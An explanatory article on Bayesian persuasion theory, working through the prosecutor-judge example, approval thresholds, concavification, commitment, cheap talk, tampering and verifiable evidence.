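# Bayesian Persuasion of an Accept-or-Reject Decision-Maker

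## What the theory assumes about senders, approvers and evidence

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through evidence. One party wants a decision to go a certain way and controls which tests take place. Another party makes the decision, reasons correctly from the results, and knows what the first party wants. Without lying, the first party can win approvals, sometimes many, that the decision-maker would refuse with full information. In the best-known example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a rational judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty but convicts 60 percent of all defendants.

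The sender chooses the tests or evidence and wants approval. The approver can only accept or reject. Economists call the approver the "receiver", since in the general theory this party may have many possible actions. The state is the unknown fact that determines whether approval is right, such as whether a drug works. The simplest models have two states, a good one in which approval is right and a bad one in which it is wrong. When the sender is a prosecutor, approval means conviction, so the good state is that the defendant is guilty.

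In the standard model the sender, such as a prosecutor or a drug company, does not know the state either. Bergemann and Morris (2019) point out in *Information Design* that the sender needs only a procedure whose results depend on the state. A prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty, but can still set up an investigation that tends to produce different evidence for guilty and innocent defendants. Similarly, a doctor can order a diagnostic test without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

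### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before any evidence arrives, the sender and the approver give the good state the same probability, the prior. After seeing a result, the approver uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a new probability, the posterior. The rule is easiest to work by hand in odds form, where the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the relative likelihood of the evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics reference, explains this form with a murder mystery.

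Suppose one in four drugs of some kind works. The prior is 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. A trial comes out positive for 90 percent of the drugs that work and 30 percent of those that do not, so a positive result is three times as likely from a working drug. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives even odds, or a posterior of 0.5. A negative result comes from 10 percent of working drugs and 70 percent of useless ones, so it is one-seventh as likely from a working drug. Dividing the prior odds by 7 gives 1 to 21, or a posterior of about 0.045.

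The trial is positive 45 percent of the time and negative 55 percent of the time, so the average posterior is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.045, or 0.25, the same as the prior. A rational approver's posteriors average to the prior for any test, a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. So no sender can make a rational approver more confident on average. But the sender can choose how the posteriors spread around that average, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every spread with that average can be produced by some test. Whether a spread benefits the sender depends on how the approver turns a belief into a decision.

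### Why a yes-or-no decision comes down to a threshold

An approver can make two mistakes. Call the cost of accepting in the bad state *a* and the cost of rejecting in the good state *b*, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the approver's posterior for the good state is *q*, then accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*a*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *qb*. Accepting is at least as good when

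(1 − *q*)*a* ≤ *qb*, which rearranges to *q* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the lowest posterior at which the approver prefers accepting to rejecting. Equivalently, the approver accepts when the odds of the good state are at least *a* to *b*. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both does not change the decision.

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example considers both errors equally bad, so the threshold is 1/2. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) uses a buyer who loses 3 by adopting a bad product and gains 1 by adopting a good one. Here *a* is 3 and *b* is 1 (the gain that a wrong rejection forgoes), so the buyer adopts only if the posterior probability that the product is good is at least 3/4. The same formula covers a choice between a safe option and a gamble. In *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and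 Carrillo, 2005), the safe option always yields 1, while the option the sender prefers yields 1/α in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The losses from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the gamble are then 1 and 1/α − 1, so the threshold is α.

In the drug trial example, a regulator with equal error costs would approve after a positive result, because the posterior is exactly at the threshold and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent approver does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little, since a sender could always aim for a posterior slightly above the threshold. A regulator who thinks a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong rejection would reject the same drug on the same evidence.

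The threshold matters to the sender because the decision depends only on which side of it the approver's belief falls. With a threshold of 3/4, posteriors of 0.76 and 0.99 both produce a yes, and posteriors of 0.74 and zero both produce a no. If the approver would reject at the prior anyway, bad news does the sender no harm, while strong enough good news wins approval. The sender has no such advantage when the approver's response rises linearly with belief. In an example from Brocas and Carrillo, a chair wants a candidate hired regardless of quality, and the hiring committee's probability of voting for the candidate is linear in the quality that discussion reveals. Because beliefs average out to the prior, the average probability of a favorable vote is the same however much discussion the chair allows, so the chair gains nothing by controlling it. The sender's advantage therefore comes from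 the accept-or-reject format, and it remains even if the approver is intelligent.

### Experiments, commitment and verifiable evidence

In this theory, an experiment is any procedure that yields results with known probabilities in each state. Two numbers fully describe the drug trial above, the 90 percent rate of positives among working drugs and the 30 percent rate among useless ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow count a prosecutor's whole investigation as one experiment, including the choices of whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Running a benchmark on software would also qualify.

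Their model lets the sender choose any experiment, including one that reveals the state with certainty, which no actual trial does. They reply that the state can be redefined as the result of the most informative experiment available, so the sender chooses how much to reveal about that result. The mathematics still works, but "full information" then means the result of the best feasible test, which may be wrong about the drug.

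Commitment is the sender's ability to bind itself, before results are in, to a known experiment and to reporting its result. Arieli and Stewart separate three assumptions that this word usually bundles together:

- The approver knows exactly which experiment the sender has chosen.
- The sender discloses everything the experiment turns up.
- The sender cannot fabricate or misreport a result.

When all of these assumptions hold, the most a sender can obtain is the full-commitment payoff. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game, so this payoff is a useful upper bound even where nobody would believe the commitment.

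Kamenica and Gentzkow give several real examples of something like this commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomized trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling the first subject, and drug companies submit trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. A soft-drink maker that runs a public taste test lets everyone watch the method and the outcome. Where no rule applies, reputation may help make a sender's commitment credible. Rayo and Segal (2009), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, argue that an internet platform that overstates the relevance of its advertisements gains clicks today but loses them later, so a patient platform will stick to its announced policy. Most of these arrangements constrain the reporting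 of results far more than the choice of what to test. The *Brady* rule, for example, applies to evidence the prosecutor already has, and the model lets the prosecutor alone decide what to investigate.

Evidence is merely verifiable when the approver can check what it sees but cannot force the sender to show everything. The sender can then withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Arieli and Stewart describe a pharmaceutical company that runs trials on different populations and includes only some of them in its application. This is selective disclosure, and its effect depends on the approver. A naive approver takes the evidence at face value, while a sophisticated one also considers how the sender selected it and what a company with better results would have shown.

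### Four ways to influence a decision

Choosing the evidence is one of several ways to influence an approver, and the others work differently enough to be worth distinguishing.

A sender can also influence an approver by paying, which changes what the approver gets from saying yes but not what the approver believes. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payment by assumption, and the law forbids it in many settings. Luo (2025), in *Paying and Persuading*, remarks that a good prosecutor cannot bribe a jury but can choose which witnesses to call. Luo also studies settings that permit both payment and persuasion. In one example, a manager wants an employee to take on a project that probably suits the employee badly. The manager's payoff is 1/2 from payment alone, 5/8 from controlling information alone, and 3/4 from the best combination of the two.

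A sender lies by reporting a result that the experiment did not produce. This is impossible if results are verifiable. Some economists have modelled an intermediate case, in which the sender can lie but faces a larger penalty the further the lie is from the truth.

Cheap talk consists of statements that a sender can make freely and nobody can check, such as "our product is safe" with no data attached. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. Bergemann and Morris stress that cheap talk differs from persuasion under commitment in its timing. In cheap talk, the sender learns the state and then picks a message, so the approver must consider what the sender would have said in each state. Under commitment, the sender picks the rule that generates messages before the state is settled, and the approver knows the rule.

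Finally, a sender can choose what everyone, including itself, finds out. *A Theory of Influence* gives the examples of a newspaper that recalls its correspondents from a country once the news from there has served its purpose, and a committee chair who calls the vote while the mood is favourable. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about the same research, describes a drug maker that must publish every study it does. After preliminary trials show no short-term side effects, the company chooses to release the drug without running follow-up trials, so it has no unfavourable results to hide.

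Brocas and Carrillo stress the difference between stopping research early and concealing results. If an approver knows that a sender has a result and will not show it, the silence is evidence, most likely of bad news. If the sender never gathered further evidence, it knows no more than the approver does, and its decision to stop reveals nothing about the state. The argument is sound as long as the approver can distinguish the two situations. An approver who sees one favourable trial often cannot tell whether the company stopped there or ran four more and withheld the results.

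### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind the theory predates the economics and came from work on arms control. Between 1966 and 1968, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, with Richard Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on repeated games in which one side knows something the other does not. The reports circulated as photocopies until a book collected them in 1995. Sorin, who reviewed the book, recalls being unable to find three of the reports in 1978 until a colleague provided copies.

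In a repeated game, a player who acts on private information reveals it. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through a case with two equally likely states, which only one player can see. If that player acts openly on the knowledge, the opponent soon infers the state, and the informed player's long-run payoff is no better than zero. Ignoring the knowledge also yields zero. The informed player can do better by choosing one row of the payoff table at random and playing it in every round, with probability 3/4 of choosing the top row in the first state and 1/4 in the second. The probability the opponent assigns to the first state then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, and this partial revelation secures the informed player an average payoff of 1. Under Aumann and Maschler's more general "splitting lemma," the informed player can produce any distribution of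 beliefs that averages to the prior.

*Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) models a sender with no private information. The sender gathers public signals one at a time, at no cost, and everybody sees each of them. The sender can influence the decision only by choosing when to stop. With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 2/3, a sender who cares mainly about getting the favoured action will still get it in half of the cases in which it is the wrong one. If one ignores the small jumps in belief between signals, the accuracy of each signal does not affect this figure, because more accurate signals only bring the stopping point sooner.

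*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) is motivated by advertising. The sender has many prospects to offer, which vary in their profit to the sender and their usefulness to the receiver. The receiver accepts when the expected usefulness exceeds a private opportunity cost. The sender does best by giving the same rating to a useful, low-margin advertisement (the "bait") and a less useful, high-margin one (the "switch"). The receiver understands this policy and still clicks, because the rating is accurate on average.

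Kamenica and Gentzkow solved the problem for any finite set of states and any preferences on either side. They name two pairs of authors, Aumann and Maschler and Brocas and Carrillo, as their closest predecessors. The subject takes its name from their article. The wider field, which also covers many decision-makers who watch one another, is now called "information design", a term Bergemann and Morris took from the economist Ina Taneva. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) defines the field as one in which the designer controls what the players know while the rules of the game stay fixed. Bergemann and Morris list applications including school grades, traffic routing and stress tests for banks.

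### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem can show what a perfectly rational approver would do under stated assumptions, but not whether such approvers exist. Laboratory experiments address that question more directly, since the experimenter sets the prior and the payoffs and can calculate how far people depart from the optimum, though the stakes are small and the task is unfamiliar to participants. Drug approval has real stakes and extensive records, but nobody can determine the regulator's prior from those records, and the truth about a drug may take years to emerge. The published test results of AI developers have the same problems, and a benchmark run that nobody reports may also leave no public trace. In experiments where AI systems choose the evidence, researchers can repeat one situation many times under different incentives, but a finding about one model may not hold for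 its successor.

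## How a prosecutor can win more convictions than there are guilty defendants

The example that opens Kamenica and Gentzkow's article can be pictured as 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. The judge knows that proportion but not which defendants are guilty, and the threshold for conviction is a 0.5 probability of guilt. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed who was guilty, the judge would convict those 30.

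The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. That makes 60 "guilty" results, 30 from guilty defendants and 30 from innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and concludes that a defendant with a "guilty" result is as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough to convict. The remaining 40 defendants, all innocent, get the result "innocent" and go free.

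The figure of 3/7 comes from Bayes' rule in odds form. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so a result must be at least 7/3 times as likely from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one to bring the odds to even. Guilty defendants produce the result every time, so innocent ones can produce it at most 3/7 of the time. If the prosecutor let half of the innocent defendants test "guilty", 65 of 100 defendants would get that result, but only 30 of them would be guilty. The posterior would be 30/65, or about 0.46, and the judge would acquit everybody.

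### What the judge gains

With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is also right about 70 defendants: the 30 guilty ones who are convicted and the 40 innocent ones who go free. The investigation replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which this judge considers equally bad. With full information, the judge would be right about all 100 defendants.

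The judge does equally well with or without the evidence because evidence helps a decision-maker only if it sometimes leads to a strictly better choice than the one they would have made anyway. After an "innocent" result, the judge acquits, as they would have without the evidence. A "guilty" result changes the verdict, but at that posterior convicting is worth no more to the judge than acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a small amount of additional information at that moment would make the judge better off.

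A rational approver who decides alone cannot lose from such evidence on average, because the approver can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that if real persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, they may not be fully rational. But members of a committee can lose on average even if they are all rational. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Persuading Voters* (2016), three voters decide by simple majority on a proposal that would make one of them gain 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner, so without evidence all three would reject it. But a politician can run a pilot test that identifies only one of the two losers. Each of the remaining voters then has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes. The proposal always passes, and before the test each voter's expected payoff is −0.3, compared with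 zero without a test.

### The general formula

Call the prior *p* and the threshold *t*, and suppose *p* is below *t*, so that the approver would reject without evidence. Let *A* be the share of cases the approver ends up accepting. The average posterior in those cases is at least *t*, and in the rejected cases it is at least zero. By Bayes plausibility the posteriors must average to the prior, so

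*p* ≥ *A* × *t* + (1 − *A*) × 0, which gives *A* ≤ *p*/*t*.

No evidence can raise the approval rate above this bound. To reach it, the sender needs a test that leaves the posterior at *t* when the result is favorable and at zero when it is not. Such a test has no false negatives, and its false positive rate is *p*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5, the false positive rate is 3/7 and the approval rate is 0.6. If the prior is already at or above the threshold, the approver accepts without evidence and the approval rate is 1.

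At any threshold, not only 0.5, the sender's best test leaves the approver with the same average loss as rejecting everything. Using the losses from the previous section, rejecting everything gives an average loss of *pb*, because the approver loses *b* on each good case. Under the sender's best test, the approver accepts every good case but also wrongly accepts a share *p*(1 − *t*)/*t* of all cases, losing *a* on each. Since *t* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the fraction (1 − *t*)/*t* equals *b*/*a*, so the average loss is again *pb*.

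The table gives some combinations, counted per 100 cases.

| Prior | Threshold | Approvals with no evidence | Approvals with full information | Approvals with the sender's best test | Of which wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 30 | 33 | 3 |
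| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 100 (no test) | 40 |

For any prior below the threshold *t*, the share of approvals that are wrong is 1 − *t*. The sender therefore gains little when the approver is demanding. At a threshold of 0.9, choosing the test yields only 3 more approvals than full disclosure. In the last row, the sender does best by finding out nothing, since evidence could only reduce approvals.

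### Why a one-word result is enough

Suppose a prosecutor's investigation has dozens of possible outcomes, some of which lead the judge to convict. Now suppose the prosecutor reports only "convict" for those outcomes and "acquit" for all the others. The judge's posterior after "convict" is a weighted average of the posteriors it replaced. The judge was willing to convict at every one of them, so the judge is willing to convict at their average, and the conviction rate stays the same. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for any number of actions. A sender can therefore do just as well with a test that only recommends an action, and a search for the sender's best test can ignore more elaborate ones.

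The prosecutor then only has to choose posteriors that average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a formula for the test that produces them. The probability of a result in a given state is the state's posterior after that result, times the result's overall frequency, divided by the state's prior. The prosecutor wants a posterior of guilt of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and zero in the rest. So an innocent defendant should test "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7, or 3/7, and a guilty one with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.3, or 1.

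The prosecutor can also find the best posteriors from a graph of the conviction rate against the judge's belief in guilt, which runs from 0 to 1. The graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. A straight line between two points on the graph, one on either side of the prior, represents a test that leads to the beliefs at its ends, in proportions that average to the prior. The line's height at the prior is that test's conviction rate, so the most the prosecutor can get is the height of the highest such line at the prior.

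For the judge, the highest line runs from the origin to the top corner of the step, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. This line and the flat top of the step form what mathematicians call the concave closure, which is shaped like a string stretched tightly over the graph. Aumann and Maschler called the procedure "concavification". The prosecutor's gain is the gap between the concave closure and the step. There is no gap from 0.5 onward, so no investigation can help a prosecutor whose judge would convict by default, as noted in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022).

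### Certain rejections and borderline approvals

In the prosecutor's best investigation, every acquitted defendant is innocent, but a convicted defendant has only a 50% chance of being guilty. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain both features by showing how the prosecutor could improve a test that lacked either one. If some guilty defendants tested "innocent", the prosecutor could redesign the test so that they tested "guilty", which would add convictions and make a "guilty" result more convincing. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after a "guilty" result, the prosecutor could let a few more innocent defendants test "guilty" and the judge would still convict.

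The same logic applies when there are more than two states. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a seller who decides how much a customer can learn from a product trial. The best trial separates customers who are sure the product is not for them from customers who are only just willing to buy. A car salesman might tell some people that a car would not suit them, because this makes the rest more willing to pay. Suppose the product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and not buying is worth 0.6. If the trial reveals only whether the value is above 0.2, 80 percent of customers buy, because values above 0.2 average exactly 0.6. With full information, only 40 percent would buy. The customers again end up no better off than if they had never considered the product.

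If the judge broke ties by acquitting, the 3/7 investigation would produce no convictions. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) shows that the prosecutor can fix this, while losing few convictions, by lowering the false positive rate a little. If 28 innocent defendants test "guilty" instead of 30, the posterior is 30/58, or about 0.52, and the judge convicts 58. Under this tie-breaking rule no single best test exists, because the prosecutor could always do better by moving the posterior a little closer to 0.5. Any margin above 0.5 benefits the judge, who in this case is right 72 times out of 100.

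### Which assumptions change the result

The calculations above assume that the prosecutor and the judge start with the same belief and that this belief is correct. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, drop the first assumption. If both sides understand the test, each side's posterior can still be computed from the other's, and the calculation is the same for every test. But the prosecutor no longer expects the judge's posterior to equal the judge's prior on average. A prosecutor who thinks half of the defendants are guilty, facing a judge who thinks 30 percent are, expects the 3/7 investigation to produce convictions 71 percent of the time.

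The accuracy of the approver's prior matters more. Suppose only 10 of the 100 defendants are guilty, but the judge believes 30 are, and the prosecutor tailors the investigation to that belief. The judge convicts about 49 defendants, 39 of them innocent, and is right 61 times, compared with 90 if the judge had acquitted everyone. An approver who is too optimistic can therefore do worse with accurately described evidence than with none. An approver who is too pessimistic can benefit. If 30 defendants are guilty but the judge believes 10 are, the prosecutor must use a much more accurate test, and the judge is right 92 times.

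The sender may also be the one who lacks information. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an experienced judge knows the base rate of guilt, and the prosecutor must infer what it might be from data on past decisions. Kosterina considers a drug company that does not know the regulator's prior and plans for the worst case. In both models, the sender can no longer simply aim to bring the receiver's belief to the threshold for accepting.

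The standard model assumes that the approver updates exactly, but small errors make little difference. Chen and Lin study approvers who may choose any action close to the best one. As long as each action is uniquely best in some state, as it is for the judge, the sender's best payoff stays close to the standard one, even if the approver's errors all favor the sender or all go against it.

Large, systematic errors do matter, and they can help either side. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that an approver who underreacts to evidence is harder to persuade. A judge who moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior will not convict until the correct posterior reaches 0.7. The prosecutor then gets at most 43 convictions, 13 of them wrong, and the judge is right 87 times, much more often than a perfect Bayesian. De Clippel and Zhang also find that a bias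 against a product can leave a shopper better off, because the seller has to offer a more informative trial. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, study another systematic error, in which the approver ignores how two aspects of the state are related.

Other errors benefit the sender. Some approvers show correlation neglect, which means they treat overlapping evidence as independent. If the judge receives the same finding in two reports and treats them as separate confirmations, the prosecutor can let about 65 percent of innocent defendants test "guilty" and win 76 convictions. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin that with enough overlapping reports, a sender can get close to its preferred outcome. The bound of *p*/*t* therefore does not always hold for real people.

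**Free choice of any test.** A limit on accuracy changes little by itself. Suppose the best available investigation detects 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly implicates 10 percent of the innocent. If the prosecutor reported its results in full, the judge would convict 34 defendants. If the prosecutor could make the investigation less accurate, so that it also labeled "guilty" a random third of the defendants it would otherwise clear, the judge would convict 56 and would again be right exactly 70 times.

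The outcome depends on whether the sender can fine-tune the test. If the prosecutor had to use that investigation as it is or not at all, the judge would convict 34 defendants and decide 90 cases correctly. The finding that the approver gains nothing requires a test that brings the approver's belief exactly to the threshold for accepting, and a sender limited to a few standard tests may not have one. Alonso and Câmara therefore describe the sender's payoff under a free choice of tests as an upper bound. The conviction rate also falls, to 43 percent, in a version by Gentzkow and Kamenica in which more informative investigations cost the prosecutor more.

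Most judges presumably consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Robertson (2018), in *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, gives the judge a payoff of 1 for a just verdict, 0 for a wrongful acquittal and −λ for a wrongful conviction. The judge then convicts when the probability of guilt is at least (1 + λ)/(2 + λ). Robertson sets λ at 2.75, the average of several experimental estimates of how much more people mind losses than they value gains, which puts the threshold at 15/19, or about 0.79. Convictions fall from 60 percent to 38 percent, and 4 in 35 innocent defendants (about 11 percent) test "guilty". Robertson emphasizes that the prosecutor still does better than with full disclosure however large λ is, though the advantage shrinks toward zero as λ grows.

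In this model, loss aversion only raises the threshold, so the general formula still applies with a different *t*. Wrongful convictions fall from 30 to 8. But this judge considers each one 3.75 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so 8 of them are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals that would result from freeing all the guilty, and the evidence is still worth nothing by the judge's own standards.

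Robertson also considers a prosecutor who misjudges how cautious the judge is. If the prosecutor underestimates λ, a "guilty" result falls short of the real threshold and the judge never convicts. A prosecutor who overestimates λ loses only some convictions. For example, one who prepares for a threshold of 0.79 and meets a judge with a threshold of 0.5 still gets 38 convictions instead of 60. Robertson proposes privately educating judges about the harm of wrongful convictions, so that prosecutors underestimate their caution. This could work only until prosecutors noticed the acquittals and adjusted. More generally, a sender who is unsure of the threshold has a reason to offer stronger evidence than a known threshold would require.

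The approver must also know how the test works. *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion* (2021) discusses a model by Beauchêne, Li and Li in which the sender deliberately leaves the test's workings vague and both sides judge each option by its worst case. In that model, the sender can get strictly more than the standard theory allows.

### Is it deception?

The prosecutor wins these convictions without lying, in the sense that the judge knows the test and sees its true result. Whether the prosecutor also avoids deceiving the judge depends on how deception is defined. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes between lying, which depends on the accepted meaning of a message, deception, which depends on what the audience comes to believe, and damage, which depends on the consequences.

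Whether the prosecutor tells the court the truth depends on the wording. If the prosecutor says "this defendant is guilty" whenever the test points to guilt, the statement is false half of the time. It is true if the prosecutor says only that the defendant got a result that every guilty person and 3 in 7 innocent people get. In the model, the two statements are the same signal because the judge draws the same conclusion from both, but an ordinary listener might not.

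Sobel defines deception as sending a message that leads to beliefs farther from the truth than another feasible message would have. A "guilty" test result for an innocent defendant seems to fit this definition, because it raises the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, while the other possible result would have lowered it to zero. But the prosecutor did not pick the result for this defendant and may not know whether the defendant is innocent. Across all 100 defendants, the judge's beliefs become more accurate, with the average squared gap between belief and truth falling from 0.21 to 0.15, but the judge's decisions do not improve.

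If deception includes choosing what someone can find out in order to keep them from a better decision, then the prosecutor deceives the judge without lying. The prosecutor could have chosen an investigation that left the judge with more accurate beliefs, and avoided it for that reason. One objection is that a judge who has already allowed for the prosecutor's strategy isn't deceived. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* considers this defense for a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adapted, they treat the signal as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, and it no longer moves their beliefs in the wrong direction. The post asks whether the copying is still deceptive at that point, and notes that some writers say it isn't, to preserve a tidy definition. The prosecutor has a better defense than the predator, because the "guilty" result is still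 informative.

The prosecutor's strategy harms innocent defendants but leaves the judge no worse off than having no evidence would. Without evidence, the 30 innocent people who are convicted would all have gone free.

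## What happens when the sender cannot bind itself

The prosecutor's 60 convictions depend on a promise to report every result honestly. The judge convicts after a "guilty" result because the same investigation clears 40 other defendants and the prosecutor reports those results too. But a prosecutor who wants convictions gains nothing by reporting an "innocent" result, and the judge knows this. If nothing enforces the promise, the outcome depends on how the prosecutor can break it. The prosecutor might invent claims, tamper with some reports, withhold facts, or secretly repeat a test until it gives a "guilty" result.

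Economists predict the outcome by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own. The judge must also form beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the prosecutor's actual strategy. One situation can have several equilibria, and the number of convictions can differ greatly between them.

### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose the prosecutor learns whether each defendant is guilty and can say anything about it without evidence. This is cheap talk, and it produces no convictions. If one statement led to conviction more often than the others, the prosecutor would make that statement about every defendant. So every statement the prosecutor makes in equilibrium must lead to conviction equally often. The judge's posteriors still average to 0.3, so at least one statement leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.3 or lower. The judge acquits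 after that statement, and therefore after all of them.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, relate this result to the graph of the sender's payoff against the approver's belief. With commitment, the sender can use any straight line that joins two points on the graph. In cheap talk, the sender can use only flat lines, because every message it sends must give it the same payoff. For the prosecutor, the only flat line that passes over a belief of 0.3 runs along the bottom of the step, where the conviction rate is zero.

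Without commitment, the prosecutor wins 60 fewer convictions per 100 defendants than with the best investigation. The judge is no worse off, because the judge is right about 70 of the 100 in both cases.

### Reports that the sender can sometimes replace

Lipnowski and colleagues mainly study the cases between full commitment and cheap talk. The sender publicly announces a test, and an institution such as a crime laboratory carries it out. With some probability, the sender can pressure the institution, learn the truth and replace the result with any message. The judge knows this probability but cannot tell whether a particular report is genuine.

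Call the probability *c*. A prosecutor who can replace the result always reports "guilty". If the announced test has a false positive rate of *f*, an innocent defendant gets a "guilty" report with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*. The judge convicts as long as this total is at most 3/7, so the prosecutor does best by choosing

*f* = (3/7 − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

If *c* is 0.2, then *f* is 2/7. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 14 get a "guilty" report through tampering, and the test wrongly flags 16 of the other 56. That makes 30 in total, the same as before. The prosecutor still wins 60 convictions but has to announce a more accurate test to make up for the tampering. When *c* reaches 3/7, the announced test must be perfect. If tampering is any more likely, a "guilty" report won't convince the judge even with a perfect test, so the judge acquits everyone and convictions fall from 60 to zero. Lipnowski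 and colleagues call such a sudden drop a "collapse of trust", and they show that it happens for some prior and some level of credibility unless the sender and approver have no conflict.

The cutoff for *c* is the false positive rate that the prosecutor would choose under full commitment, so it is much lower when the approver is demanding. A judge who needs a 0.9 probability of guilt stops convicting once the chance of tampering passes about 5 percent. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested a two-state, two-action version of this model in the laboratory.

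The judge gains nothing from the more accurate test, because the tampering cancels the improvement. Some approvers, however, gain when the sender becomes less credible. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The firm initially thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. It makes a large investment if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, none if it is below 1/4, and a small one in between. If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report leads the firm to put that probability at either 3/4 or 1/4, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can override the bank a third of the time, the best report fully reveals whether the economy is good or bad, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

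The firm gains from the leader's lower credibility because the independent bank's bad news was vague enough that the firm would still make a small investment. A less credible leader has to make bad news more precise so that the firm will believe good news. The prosecutor cannot make bad news more precise, since an "innocent" result already proves innocence. This kind of accept-or-reject decision-maker therefore cannot expect better evidence merely because the sender has become less trustworthy.

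### Senders who know the truth and can prove it

Now suppose that the prosecutor cannot forge anything, but knows whether the defendant is guilty and can prove it. The standard analysis comes from two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In their example, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it, and a buyer decides how much to buy. The seller of the best product proves its quality, because the buyer would otherwise assume something lower. The seller of the second-best product then has the same reason to prove its quality, and so on down to the worst. A buyer who gets no proof can therefore conclude that the product is the worst. Economists call this argument "unraveling".

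In the judge's case, the unraveling takes a single step. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor proves it and wins a conviction. The prosecutor is therefore silent only when the defendant is innocent, so the judge acquits whenever there is no proof. The judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the other 70, which is the right decision every time. The judge does much better here than when the prosecutor doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty and commits in advance to what will be disclosed.

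In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) explain why the prosecutor no longer gets the 60 convictions. To keep them, a prosecutor who knows that a defendant is innocent would have to send the persuasive message 3 times in 7 and an unpersuasive one otherwise, but would rather send the persuasive message every time. A test with random errors avoids this problem. Koessler and Skreta model senders who know the state but still commission such a test, and find that the 3/7 outcome is an equilibrium.

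The facts of a case can also take the place of random errors. Titova and Zhang show that if the approver has only two actions and there are many states, each unlikely, the sender can reach or nearly reach the full-commitment payoff. Suppose there are 100 equally likely kinds of case, and the defendant is guilty in 30 and innocent in 70. The defendant's car was near the scene in all 30 kinds with a guilty defendant and in 30 of those with an innocent one. Whenever the car was there, a prosecutor who knows everything about the case proves that it was and shows nothing else. After seeing this proof, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts, so 60 percent of defendants are convicted. In the other 40 kinds of case, the car was somewhere else, so the prosecutor cannot prove that it was near the scene.

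This equilibrium requires the judge to accept the evidence about the car even though the prosecutor might have been able to prove guilt. The judge has no reason to be suspicious if the prosecutor never offers more than this, even when the defendant is guilty. To rule out other statements, Titova and Zhang assume that when the prosecutor says something unexpected, the judge believes the true state is the one worst for the prosecutor among those consistent with the statement.

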